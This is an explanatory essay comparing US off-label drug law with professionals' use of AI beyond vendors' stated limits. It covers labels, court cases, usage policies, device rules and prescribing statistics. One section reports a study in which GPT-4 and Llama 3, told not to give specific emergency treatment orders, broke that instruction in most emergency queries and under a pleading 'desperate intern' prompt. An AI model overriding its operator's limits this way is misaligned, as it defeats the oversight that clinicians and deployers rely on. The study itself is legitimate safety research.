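# Off-label drug law and the use of AI beyond vendor-stated limits

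## What is off-label prescribing, and why is it legal?

Off-label prescribing is the use of an approved drug in a way that its label does not list. The label is the text in the package insert that states the drug's uses, doses and warnings, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. American doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, and they often do, especially for cancer patients and children. Courts, insurers and licensing boards have spent decades working out who is responsible for the results. A similar question now arises when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use AI systems for tasks that the vendor has not tested or has warned against.

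### How a drug gets its label

American drug law regulated labels before it regulated the drugs themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (2019), Congress in 1906 required sellers to declare any alcohol or opium on the label, and classed a drug with a false or misleading label as "misbranded". Congress began requiring drugs to be safe in 1938 and effective in 1962.

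A company that wants to sell a new drug must file an application with the FDA. In *Cynthia Richardson, et al. v. James Miller, M.D., et al.* (2000), a malpractice case about a drug given to halt premature labour, the Tennessee Court of Appeals listed what the application contains: the drug's components, the manufacturing process, samples, studies of safety and efficacy, and a proposed label. *The Law, Economics, and Medicine of Off-Label Prescribing* (Comanor and Needleman, 2016) describes the three phases of these studies. In Phase I, researchers look for side effects, usually in healthy volunteers. In Phase II, they compare the drug with a placebo or another drug for one specific condition, and in Phase III they repeat the comparison on a much larger scale.

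A drug's maker chooses which uses to study, and the FDA reviews only those uses, each separately. The FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* explains to patients that "safe" means the drug's benefits for a particular use outweigh its potential risks, so a safe drug can still have side effects. Once the evidence satisfies the agency, its staff and the maker negotiate the wording of the label, which has up to seventeen sections, from indications and dosage to patient counselling. The FDA will refuse an application if the proposed label gives instructions for a use that the studies do not support.

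The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, so the same pill can be on-label for one patient and off-label for another. The difference may have little to do with pharmacology. On 30 September 2026, for example, the FDA extended the label of mavacamten, a drug for a disease in which thickened heart muscle obstructs blood flow, from adults to children weighing at least 30 kg. The agency based its decision on a Phase III trial in adolescents, as Halpern (2026) reports in *FDA Expands Mavacamten Label to Pediatric Patients With oHCM*. A cardiologist who prescribed the drug to a 14-year-old on 29 September was prescribing off-label. Two days later, the same prescription was on-label.

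### Three ways to go off-label

A prescription is off-label when the drug's label doesn't cover the condition, the patient group, the dose or the route. Gabapentin's label covers epileptic seizures and the nerve pain that can follow shingles, but doctors also prescribe it for menopausal hot flashes. Prescribing mavacamten to a teenager was off-label because of the patient's age until the label changed. For dose and route, the FDA gives the examples of a patient who takes two tablets a day when the drug is approved at one, and a patient who swallows a drug as a solution when it is approved as a capsule. Length of treatment also counts, since patients may take a drug for years that its maker may have tested for only eight weeks.

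One prescription can depart from the label in several of these ways at once. In 1999, doctors began reporting that they had given sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra, to infants with dangerously high blood pressure in the lungs, a condition and a patient group that the label did not cover.

### Silence and contraindication

Labels do not mention most off-label uses at all, and lawyers and doctors disagree about what that omission means. James Beck and Elizabeth Azari, whose 1998 article courts often cite, argue that off-label status carries "no medical information", so a patient cannot infer from it that a treatment is risky, novel or untried. Rosoff and Coleman (2011), in *The Case for Legal Regulation of Physicians' Off-Label Prescribing*, are far more worried. They sort off-label uses into four groups: uses supported by high-quality evidence, uses supported by some evidence, uses justified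 by a need to innovate, and uses with no justification.

The two views can be reconciled. The label omits off-label uses whether or not good trials support them. Beck and Azari are right that a use's absence from the label is not evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety either, and the patient loses the assurance that an FDA review would have given. A doctor who wants to know how well a use is supported has to look in journals, professional guidelines, or compendia, which are reference works that assess both labelled and unlabelled uses.

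A contraindication, unlike a use that the label doesn't mention, is in the broad sense any use that the label warns against because harm is known or expected, though FDA rules put contraindications in a separate section of the label from warnings and precautions. Terbutaline, the drug in the Tennessee Court of Appeals case, was approved by the FDA for asthma. In the mid-1970s doctors found that it also relaxed the muscles of the womb and could delay a premature birth. The label did not mention this use until 1980 or 1981, when the maker, after reports of adverse reactions, added a warning against one form of it. A later version stated that terbutaline "should not be used" to stop labour and listed possible harms to the mother, including an irregular heartbeat and a poor supply of blood to the heart. Federal law did not stop doctors from prescribing it for that purpose, and they continued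 to do so, but they now had specific notice of a specific harm.

### Why labels lag behind practice

A maker can ask the FDA to add a use by filing a supplemental application. Few do. Comanor and Needleman count 294 such applications for new uses between 2000 and 2006, about two percent of the nearly 14,000 supplemental applications that makers filed for all purposes. Their explanation is economic, and they put it in a formula for the extra profit a maker can expect from testing a second use:

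π = p·S₁ + (1 − p)·S₂ + (X − C)

Here p is the chance that the trials succeed, S₁ the sales gained if they do, and S₂ the change in sales if they fail. X is what the maker saves by no longer risking penalties for off-label marketing, and C is the cost of the trials. Much of the argument depends on S₂ being negative. A maker whose drug already sells well off-label has those sales without any trial, and could lose them if a trial fails.

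Comanor and Needleman cite average costs, in 2013 dollars, of $58.6 million for Phase II trials and $255.4 million for Phase III. Nearly 44 percent of Phase II trials and more than 10 percent of Phase III trials fail, so the chance of getting through both is about one half. A maker that would stop if Phase II failed can expect to spend roughly $200 million, so success would have to be worth about $400 million to break even, leaving S₂ and X aside. The averages come mostly from drugs seeking their first approval, and a second use of a familiar drug may well be cheaper to test. Even so, the expense is hard to justify for a rare disease or for a drug that few children need.

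Widespread off-label use also makes the trials harder to run. The Congressional Research Service points out that a patient who can already get the drug from a doctor has little reason to join a study and risk receiving the placebo. Researchers without a maker's backing struggle to find funds. Makers do have incentives to seek approval for a new use, because it earns the sponsor a period of exclusive sales and a competitor may win approval first. They sometimes test a further use, as in the mavacamten trial.

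The FDA can also make it easier to add a new use to a drug's label by asking for less new evidence. In 2026 it extended the approval of Anktiva, a bladder cancer drug, to a form of the disease outside the original label. It relied on the evidence behind the drug's 2024 approval for a related form and did not require a new trial (Halpern, 2026, *FDA Approval Expands Anktiva to BCG-Unresponsive Papillary Bladder Cancer*). The agency has been considering a wider framework for repurposing existing drugs. Patient and industry groups have warned it not to discourage investment in the process, according to *Drug repurposing*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

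### Why the law permits it

The FDA regulates drugs and their makers, while each state regulates its own doctors and pharmacies. Off-label prescribing is legal because it falls under the states' authority, not the FDA's.

The FDA gave its fullest account of the reasoning in August 1972, in a proposed rule in the government's official journal, the Federal Register (1972). Doctors had been asking whether they could prescribe outside the label without breaking the law or inviting a malpractice suit. The agency answered that the new-drug provisions of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act apply only when a drug is shipped. They forbid anyone to ship a new drug across state lines for an unapproved use without first filing a plan to investigate it. In 1948 Congress extended the Act's provisions on adulterated and misbranded goods to cover what happens after shipment, but left the new-drug provisions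 unchanged. Once a drug has reached a local pharmacy for its approved use, therefore, a physician may change the dose or other conditions of use "without informing or obtaining the approval of the Food and Drug Administration".

To support this reading, the notice cited the debates in Congress before the 1938 and 1962 laws, in which members repeatedly said they did not want to interfere with medical practice. They expected patients with a complaint to sue for malpractice.

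The 1972 text qualified physicians' freedom to prescribe off-label. It told them to recognise an unapproved use as "investigational" and to bear in mind the ethics of research on human patients. It also said that if such a use spread or became dangerous, the FDA could add a contraindication to the label, require the manufacturer to sponsor trials, restrict the drug to certain pharmacies or qualified doctors, or withdraw it. All of these measures work by regulating the product. For example, the FDA attaches a safety programme to mavacamten, and the heart monitoring that adults need now applies to younger patients as well.

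The FDA never made the 1972 rule final. The rule has authority because it interprets the statute and because the agency has repeated that interpretation. A 1982 FDA bulletin to doctors called unlabelled uses "appropriate and rational in certain circumstances", a more favourable description than "investigational". The agency quoted the bulletin in its *Citizen Petition Regarding the Food and Drug Administration's Policy on Promotion* (1994).

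In 1997, Congress put the principle into law for medical devices. Under Section 396 of Title 21 of the United States Code, *Practice of medicine* (2024), the Act may not be read to "limit or interfere with" a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition or disease within a legitimate relationship with the patient. The FDA can still restrict how a device is sold and labelled, and the ban on promoting unapproved uses remains. The section covers only devices, which include some medical AI software. For drugs, a doctor's freedom to prescribe off-label still rests on the older reasoning and on court rulings.

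The Supreme Court endorsed that freedom in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001). AcroMed, a device maker, had twice asked the FDA to clear bone screws for spinal surgery through a quick route for devices "substantially equivalent" to ones on the market. The FDA refused both times, the second time citing risks that other spinal devices did not pose. In December 1985, AcroMed and its consultant, Buckman, split the device into parts, renamed them, and applied again for use in the long bones of the arms and legs. The FDA cleared the parts two months later. Surgeons still used the screws in spines, and about 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many of the patients argued that AcroMed and Buckman had deceived the FDA about what the screws were for.

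The Court held that federal law displaces such claims, because policing fraud on the FDA is the FDA's job. It called off-label use of devices "an accepted and necessary corollary" of the agency's task of regulating products without directly interfering in medicine. Later writers rely heavily on that phrase, but it supports the holding without being part of it, because the Court was not asked whether the surgeons had acted properly. The Court also drew on Beck and Azari's article, and Beck had co-written a brief in the case for another device maker, Medtronic Sofamor Danek. Still, the case shows how far the principle reaches, since the surgeons were free to use the device for a purpose that the FDA had twice declined to clear.

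A doctor does not need FDA approval to prescribe a drug for an off-label use, but four other legal controls still apply. An injured patient can sue for negligence, which is conduct below the standard of care the law expects of a competent professional in the circumstances. The doctor must obtain informed consent, meaning the patient's agreement after hearing the material risks and alternatives. Federal law limits how the drug's maker may promote an unapproved use. The state licensing board can restrict or revoke the doctor's licence.

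### British practice

British law distinguishes off-label use from the use of unlicensed medicines. Off-label use means much the same as it does in America. The Pharmaceutical Journal defines it as the use of a licensed medicine outside its authorised indication, route, dose or patient group. An unlicensed medicine has no British licence at all. Examples include imported medicines, products still in trials, and a class known in the trade as "specials". British prescribers may also use these, under professional guidance. The FDA's 1972 reasoning would not cover them, because it applies to drugs the agency has already approved for at least one use.

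In *Off-label or unlicensed use of medicines*, the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), says it is good practice for prescribers to tell patients as much as they need or may think relevant, and to explain the reasons for the choice where evidence is limited or the use is innovative. Prescribers are also responsible for reporting suspected adverse reactions through the national Yellow Card Scheme, whether or not the medicine is licensed for the use. In its 1972 notice, the FDA said only that sending in results was "sometimes" in the interests of the physician and the public.

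## How do an AI vendor's stated limits differ from a drug label?

A drug label is one document, and the FDA approves its wording. An AI vendor's stated limits are everything it publishes about uses that people should avoid or that nobody has tested. Vendors spread these limits across several documents written for different reasons, and no regulator checks most of them. A doctor or lawyer who comes across a limit has to work out what kind it is before deciding how much weight to give it.

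### Where vendors write their limits

AI software that the FDA has authorised as a medical device comes with indications and instructions for use, which work much like a drug label. For example, Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke analyses medical images for signs of stroke. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes its sole function as alerting a physician to suspected cases so that the physician can review them first. The FDA cleared it for that purpose, not for diagnosis.

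General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come instead with a model card or system card, in which the vendor describes the model's test results and known weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews the card for Anthropic's newest Claude models under headings such as biological threats, cybersecurity and the safety of AI agents. These mostly concern misuse and loss of control, whereas a drug label is mostly about patients.

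A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbids customers to build or offer tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also forbids "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and lists law and medicine among those areas. Neither rule names a disease, a patient group or a type of legal case. Both depend on whether a person is involved, so a doctor who consults OpenAI's ChatGPT about a diagnosis and then decides for herself appears to be within the policy.

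A contract can change an AI vendor's stated limits for a particular customer. OpenAI, for example, may grant a partner an exception to some restrictions, but the exception covers only that partner and the agreed use. Two organisations could therefore use the same model under different limits, whereas hospitals that buy the same drug get the same label.

Apps also put disclaimers on the screen. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* (Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, 2025) examines Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app with a GPT-4 chatbot called "AI Doctor". When first opened, the app shows a notice that it is no substitute for professional medical advice. The chatbot then introduces itself as, for example, a cardiologist, and may suggest diagnoses and treatments.

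### Four kinds of limit

Readers can understand a limit better by asking why the vendor wrote it than by looking at which document it appears in.

Some limits only mark where testing or review stopped. The FDA, for example, has not reviewed Brainomix 360 as a diagnostic tool. Like a drug label's silence about an off-label use, such a limit is not evidence of danger or safety. But an AI system can be expected to lose some accuracy outside the conditions in which it was tested. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for diagnostic radiology, of which 70 were less accurate on data outside their training and validation sets. About half lost 5 percent or less, but a few lost more than 20 percent. Those systems were still doing the job they were built for, so a professional who gives a system a new job should expect at least as much loss of accuracy and needs some other way to check its answers.

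A limit can also record a known failure, which makes it resemble a contraindication. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, recounts that the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot warned surgeons in the manual not to remove the prostate of a patient who was obese or had already had lower abdominal surgery. Warnings about chatbots tend to be vaguer. According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, OpenAI warned in its 2025 policy that output may be incorrect. That is true of every answer, so it doesn't help a professional decide which answers to distrust. A specific warning deserves more weight than any other kind of limit, because the vendor has presumably seen the failure or has good reason to expect it.

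Vendors forbid some uses to prevent misuse, and these limits may have nothing to do with how well the system works. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two November releases as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards", while organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A vendor can also change the safeguards without changing the model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the biology blocks on the earlier Fable 5 by about 85 percent because they had stopped too many harmless questions. Anthropic still barred dual-use work, which could also help someone cause harm, in fields such as virology and toxicology. A toxicologist whose question Fable blocks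 can therefore infer that Anthropic sees a risk of misuse, but not whether the answer would have been right. The limit still matters because it protects third parties and because a customer who gets round it may lose access.

Vendors write a fourth kind of limit mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Baker Donelson reads this as an attempt to limit liability and notes that the tools would still answer legal and medical questions. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* says Google and Anthropic use disclaimers for the same purpose. These are outsiders' readings of the vendors' motives, but they fit OpenAI's conduct. According to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*,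 the company had presented ChatGPT as a place to take health questions. Users can learn almost nothing about accuracy from such a limit, because it covers both the questions the model answers well and those it answers badly.

A single limit can serve several purposes. For example, OpenAI's rule about human review may protect patients as well as OpenAI. As a rough test, a limit probably reflects something the vendor knows about how its system performs if it names a particular task or patient group or comes with test results, but probably not if it covers all of medicine and law.

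### Which AI software is a medical device

A vendor's stated limit has formal status under drug and device law only if the software is a medical device. Whether it is one depends on its intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. Davis explains that a disclaimer alone can't settle this, because the FDA may also look at marketing, press releases, training documents and what customers do with the product.

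In 2016, Congress took some software for clinicians out of the definition of a device. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and CITI Program, a training provider, both set out the test, which has four criteria. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests and monitoring equipment.
2. It works with medical information, such as patient data and trusted clinical references.
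3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not drive it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads scans is still a device even if it explains its output. A text-based assistant for doctors may fall outside device regulation if it shows the reasons for its recommendations. Software with a medical purpose that patients or their carers use directly is generally a device.

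The FDA interprets these criteria in guidance, most recently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a 2022 version in January. Critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the FDA was imposing conditions with no clear basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the new version as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The guidance does not specifically mention AI, however, and the agency issued it without asking for public comment, according to Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). In Healthcare Innovation's *AI at the Bedside* (2026), two lawyers, one of whom spent nearly 30 years in the FDA's legal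 office, conclude that hospitals will have to do more of the evaluation themselves for tools the agency does not actively oversee.

### When "off-label" is law and when it is analogy

Off-label law applies directly to a cleared AI device. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The federal statute on practitioners' use of devices covers them as it covers bone screws. Kim describes how off-label use of Brainomix 360 might begin. Doctors who found its alerts usually right could come to treat an alert as a diagnosis, and this could become ordinary practice before anyone had studied it. Kim gives no case in which this has happened, but it is plausible because a model that flags strokes has in effect learned to recognise them.

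Even for its labelled use, a cleared AI device usually has less evidence behind it than a drug. Of the 1,247 devices that Kim counted, 1,195 reached the market through 510(k), the same quick route for "substantially equivalent" products that AcroMed used for its bone screws. Kim writes that the route has no testing requirements at all. That seems too strong, since the Congressional Research Service lists performance testing among the things the FDA compares. But a 2024 study that Kim cites found that makers had disclosed a clinical trial for only 3 percent of AI devices.

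For a general-purpose model, "off-label" is only an analogy. As of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. It had given "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, to one such application for patients, from RecovryAI. A doctor who asks ChatGPT about a patient is therefore not departing from an approved medical use, because there is none. An off-label drug has at least passed trials for one condition, from which the doctor knows something about its side effects and safe doses. A closer comparison might be with what British law calls an unlicensed medicine, although a company normally needs a licence to sell a medicine but needs no FDA authorisation to sell a chatbot for general use. The analogy is looser still for lawyers, because no American agency approves legal software for particular kinds of case.

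Some companies sell AI for a medical purpose without authorisation, so there is no label for a user to depart from. Freyer and colleagues searched app stores and the web in November 2024 for health applications built on language models. None they found was approved as a medical device in the United States or the European Union, though a few only took notes or did other routine work. They argue that Health Tracker is a device because its maker claims a medical purpose for it, which would mean the maker skipped the approval.

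### Can an instruction keep a model within its limits?

In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether a written instruction would stop a general-purpose model from acting like a regulated device. They used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, and began each conversation by telling the model that it was a decision-support tool without FDA authorisation. They told it that it could inform a health professional's judgment but not replace or direct it, and that giving a specific diagnosis or treatment order would break this rule, especially in an emergency.

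The researchers then asked each model for advice on preventive care, then for help with an emergency such as cardiac arrest or sepsis, and finally pleaded for help as a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They did this five times in each of five medical specialties, which gave 25 answers per model to each request.

Both models kept to the rule on preventive care, although Llama 3 began to break it four times before replacing its text with an apology. In emergencies, GPT-4 broke the rule in all of its answers and Llama 3 in 52 percent. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 broke it in 80 percent and Llama 3 in 36 percent, so ordinary questions about an emergency got past the rule more often than this trick did.

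Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. Their table of examples seems to contradict this, since it lists aspirin as a Llama 3 suggestion for anaphylaxis, acute stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat anaphylaxis or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

Both models are now long out of date, and the researchers were applying 2022 FDA guidance that has since been replaced. Vendors have also added safeguards that go beyond instructions. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards could block questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to another model. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions, according to the consultancy Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. These filters guard against misuse but do not confine a model to an approved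 medical use, which Weissman and colleagues thought might require new methods. They suggested that regulators could instead authorise a model for "generalized" decision support, without tying it to one condition.

The experiment also shows that a doctor who asks a model a broad question may get an answer outside the model's limits without having decided to seek one, whereas prescribing a drug off-label is a decision.

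### How a model differs from a drug

A regulator approves a drug label, whereas OpenAI writes its usage policy alone. The policy's changelog has fourteen entries since February 2021. A vendor that sets its own limits may forbid a use its model handles well, or fail to mention one it handles badly.

AI vendors change their models as well as the stated limits. Terbutaline, by contrast, remained the same molecule when its label changed, so the early reports of harm were still relevant. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.1 came between them and was available by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A study of one version may not hold for the next, because a known failure may disappear and a new one may appear.

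Makers of cleared devices have less freedom to change them, because they normally have to go back to the FDA for a significant change unless the agency has already accepted a plan that describes the change and how the maker will assess it. Kim doubts that such plans suit AI, because small changes can have large and unpredictable effects. When researchers repeatedly retrained BERT, an early language model, with a different random starting point for its final layer, its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

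A drug maker cannot watch a consultation or stop a doctor from writing a prescription, but an AI vendor can often monitor how its model is used and cut off access. OpenAI does the first and can do the second, and Anthropic made 30-day retention of all traffic mandatory for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Forrester. The vendor loses most of this power if a hospital runs a model on its own computers, which Freyer and colleagues recommend considering to keep patient data from third parties. Where the vendor does keep control, it enforces some of its limits and only states others, and a professional may reasonably suspect that it cares less about a limit it could enforce but doesn't.

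Doctors also know more about drugs than about AI. When they prescribe off-label, they can draw on years of training in how drugs act and interact, but few have comparable training in machine learning. To get a licence, American doctors typically need a medical degree, a passing exam score, at least a year of residency and a character check. Davis points out that none of this requires any understanding of AI, and concludes that doctors may be unable to make a fully informed decision about using an AI device off-label. This conclusion is based on licensing rules rather than measurements of what doctors know, so it may be too pessimistic about some of them.

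Expertise would solve only part of the problem. Kim contrasts AI with a catheter. A doctor can tell from a catheter's diameter and flow rate where else in the body it could safely go, but nobody can inspect a neural network this way. A neural network is more like Adderall, a drug for attention disorders whose effect on appetite was discovered only through testing. One doctor then prescribed it to about 800 children for weight loss. Drug trials also establish safe doses, which offer some protection when a doctor prescribes the drug for something else, but testing an AI system for one task sets no comparable safe limit for another.

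Finally, many people may rely on the same flawed model. Freyer and colleagues told the chatbot AI Doctor about shortness of breath, chest pain, anxiety and nausea after a long flight. It suggested jet lag and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise, without mentioning pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill. The app had an estimated 5 million or more downloads. A language model's answers vary, and one conversation can't show how many other users received similar advice, but they all used the same product. A dangerous drug can also harm many patients in the same way, but an AI's errors are in the advice itself. Doctors who assess a patient independently tend to make different mistakes, so a second opinion can catch the first doctor's error, while a second opinion from the same model may repeat it.

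### The view that little of this is new

Smith and Price (2025), in *Do Specialized Medical LLMs Demand a Radically New Approach*, are sceptical that AI has created a new problem here. They were replying to Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had criticised European device law as a poor fit for language models adapted to medicine. Under that law, a maker defines the intended use and then assesses the risks of that use. Onitiu and colleagues want makers to start from all reasonably foreseeable uses, intended or not. Davis makes a similar proposal for the FDA's review of AI devices.

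Smith and Price answer that medicine has long used products that can do more than their makers intended. Doctors use drugs and devices off-label, and regulators have always struggled to say where control of the product ends and the practice of medicine begins. Smith and Price accept that language models have a wider range of abilities, and that open-ended conversation makes it harder to separate what a system can do from what it is for. But they see this breadth as a reason against the proposed reform, because a maker cannot foresee everything that clinicians will ask, and requiring it to try could make the rules unworkable.

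Their argument is persuasive for the products they discuss, which have passed review for some medical use. It applies less easily to a general-purpose model, because the off-label tradition assumes that someone has already examined the product for at least one purpose. They expect that hospitals and other health systems will often have to monitor how AI systems perform in practice. A hospital can find out what happened to the patient afterwards, which a vendor usually cannot.

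## How common is off-label prescribing, and how do patients fare?

Following up patients is hard for off-label drugs too. A prescription usually names the drug but not the condition, so to tell whether a use was off-label, researchers have to survey doctors or patients, or find records that give the reason. Estimates of the off-label share of prescriptions in the general population range from 11 to 44 percent. The few researchers who have also tracked harm found that it depended heavily on the evidence behind each use.

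### How many prescriptions are off-label

A widely quoted estimate that 21 percent of prescriptions are off-label comes from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006). The paper used a 2001 survey of American office doctors and covered 160 drugs, the 100 most used and 60 others picked at random. According to Dartmouth Medical School's *Doctors Widely Prescribe Drugs For Uses Not Approved by the FDA* (2006), 3,500 doctors reported on their patients for two consecutive working days each quarter. From these reports the researchers estimated that 150 million of 725 million prescriptions a year were off-label. They then looked up each off-label use in Drugdex, one of the compendia, and found that 73 percent had little or no scientific support.

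Off-label use made up 46 percent of prescriptions for anticonvulsants and 46 percent of those for heart drugs other than blood pressure and cholesterol drugs. Gabapentin had the highest off-label share of any single drug, at 83 percent. The evidence for off-label use was weakest in psychiatry. AHRQ's *One of every five medications approved for certain diagnoses are prescribed*, from the federal health research agency that helped pay for the study, reports strong support for only 4 percent of off-label psychiatric use and 11 percent of off-label use of allergy drugs. Diabetes drugs were the only class in which supported off-label uses outnumbered unsupported ones.

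A Canadian estimate is about half the American one. Eguale (2012) reported it in a doctoral thesis at McGill University, *Novel use of electronic health record (EHR) to estimate the prevalence*. He used a Quebec record system that required doctors to select a reason for every prescription. Of 253,347 prescriptions by 113 primary care doctors, 11 percent were off-label, and 79 percent of those lacked strong evidence. The rate was lower than the American one partly because Eguale included every drug and only adult patients. He also ignored dose and age, so a drug counted as on-label whenever it was prescribed for an approved condition.

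Here too, off-label rates varied widely by drug class. Two thirds of anticonvulsant prescriptions and 44 percent of antipsychotic prescriptions were off-label, but almost no prescriptions for cholesterol-lowering drugs were. The rates also depend on which uses each country has approved. In Quebec, 99 percent of gabapentin prescriptions were off-label, in part because Canada had approved the drug only for seizures, while the American label came to include pain after shingles.

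Newer American estimates are higher. *Off‐Label Use of Pharmaceuticals* (Bradford, Turner and Williams, 2018) used a statistical method that allows for off-label uses the data don't show. It estimated that the off-label rate rose from 29.9 percent in 1993 to 38.3 percent in 2008, and found that doctors prescribed off-label more often when there were fewer approved alternatives. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) compared 1.6 million prescriptions from a household survey for 2016 to 2021 with lists of approved uses. About 44 percent were off-label when each drug was checked against the condition it was meant to treat, but only 25 percent were when it was checked against any condition the patient had. This gap of roughly 19 percentage points between the two definitions is more than twice the rise that Bradford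 and colleagues found over fifteen years.

Blankart and Lichtenberg also classed 54 percent of prescriptions as contraindicated, but this is a doubtful measure of dangerous prescribing. Their method flags a prescription if the patient reports any condition in a broad disease category listed among the drug's contraindications. It flagged 56 percent of on-label prescriptions and 49 percent of off-label ones.

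In psychiatry, Vijay, Becker and Ross (2018), in *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs*, found an off-label prescription in only 12.9 percent of visits, but their estimate was deliberately conservative and left out patients with more than one diagnosis. Some psychiatric drugs are now known mainly for an off-label use. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, but doctors often prescribe it for insomnia and anxiety, and Americans filled about 24 million prescriptions for it in 2019, according to *Off-Label Policy Through the Lens of Trazodone Usage and Spending* (2025). In Quebec, 93 percent of trazodone prescriptions were off-label, and none of those off-label prescriptions had strong evidence behind them. Gabapentin use has also kept growing, and in 2024 gabapentin was the fifth most prescribed drug in the United States, according to Drug Topics'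 *Gabapentin Rises to Fifth Most Prescribed Medication in Community Pharmacy* (2025).

### Children and cancer patients

The makers of many drugs have never tested them rigorously in children, so paediatricians often have no labelled option. Rutgers University's *Office-based doctors are ordering medications off-label for children at increasing rates* describes a study of American office visits from 2006 to 2015. Among visits at which a doctor ordered at least one drug, the share with an off-label order rose from 42 to 47 percent. For newborns it was 83 percent. The usual reason was the child's condition rather than age. Healio (2019) reports that about three quarters of the off-label orders were for a condition missing from the label. Antihistamines and antibiotics for respiratory infections were among the most common.

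*Putting Pediatric Off-Label Prescribing on the Map* (Bazzano, 2012) found off-label prescribing at 62 percent of children's prescription visits between 2001 and 2004. The Rutgers researchers counted only drugs that act throughout the body, so comparing the two studies does not show that the practice later declined. *Off‑label and unapproved pediatric drug utilization* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2024) pooled 45 studies from around the world and estimated that 56 percent of prescriptions in hospital wards were off-label or unlicensed. *Effects of the Off-Label Drug Prescription in the Paediatric Population in Spain* found that about 7 percent of Spanish paediatricians' prescriptions were off-label both before and after a European law to encourage research in children.

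Cancer doctors often prescribe drugs off-label because a drug approved for one type or stage of tumour may work against another. Blankart and Lichtenberg cite a study of American insurance claims from 1997 to 2007 in which 41 percent of cancer drug use was off-label. *Advancing perspectives on the off-label use of anticancer drugs* cites a rate of 55 percent among American women with breast cancer, and an Australian study in which 85 percent of patients received at least one drug outside its approved use. The Australian figure is so high partly because it counts patients, each of whom may take many drugs.

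### Adverse events in Quebec

The Quebec system also recorded why doctors stopped a drug, so researchers could compare harm as well as frequency. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues (2016) followed 46,021 adults who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. They counted an adverse event when a doctor stopped a drug because of an adverse or allergic reaction, and found 3,484. Nausea, headache and muscle pain were among the most common. Some were more serious, such as a change in the heart's electrical rhythm in patients who took quetiapine, an antipsychotic, for depression.

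| Type of use | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk relative to on-label use (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 | 1 |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 1.44 (1.30–1.60) |
| Off-label with strong evidence | 13.2 | 1.10 (0.88–1.38) |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 1.54 (1.37–1.72) |

The relative risks are adjusted for the drug's class and age, and for the patient's age, sex, other illnesses, number of drugs and continuity of care. Off-label use as a whole carried a 44 percent higher risk than on-label use, but nearly all of the excess came from uses without strong evidence, which carried a 54 percent higher risk than on-label use. The Hospitalist's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events* mistakenly reports the 54 percent figure as a comparison with off-label use that has good evidence. The excess is modest in absolute terms, at about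 one extra adverse event for every 1,100 months of treatment.

Eguale and colleagues report that well-supported off-label uses carry "the same risk" as on-label use, but their data are too imprecise to establish this. Such uses made up only about a fifth of off-label prescriptions, and the confidence interval includes a risk 38 percent higher. Still, that interval barely overlaps with the one for unsupported uses, so the difference in risk between supported and unsupported uses is unlikely to be due to chance.

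A use counted as having strong evidence only if DrugPoints, a compendium based on the same information as Drugdex, rated the drug as effective or probably effective for the condition, recommended it for most or all patients with it, and cited at least one randomised trial.

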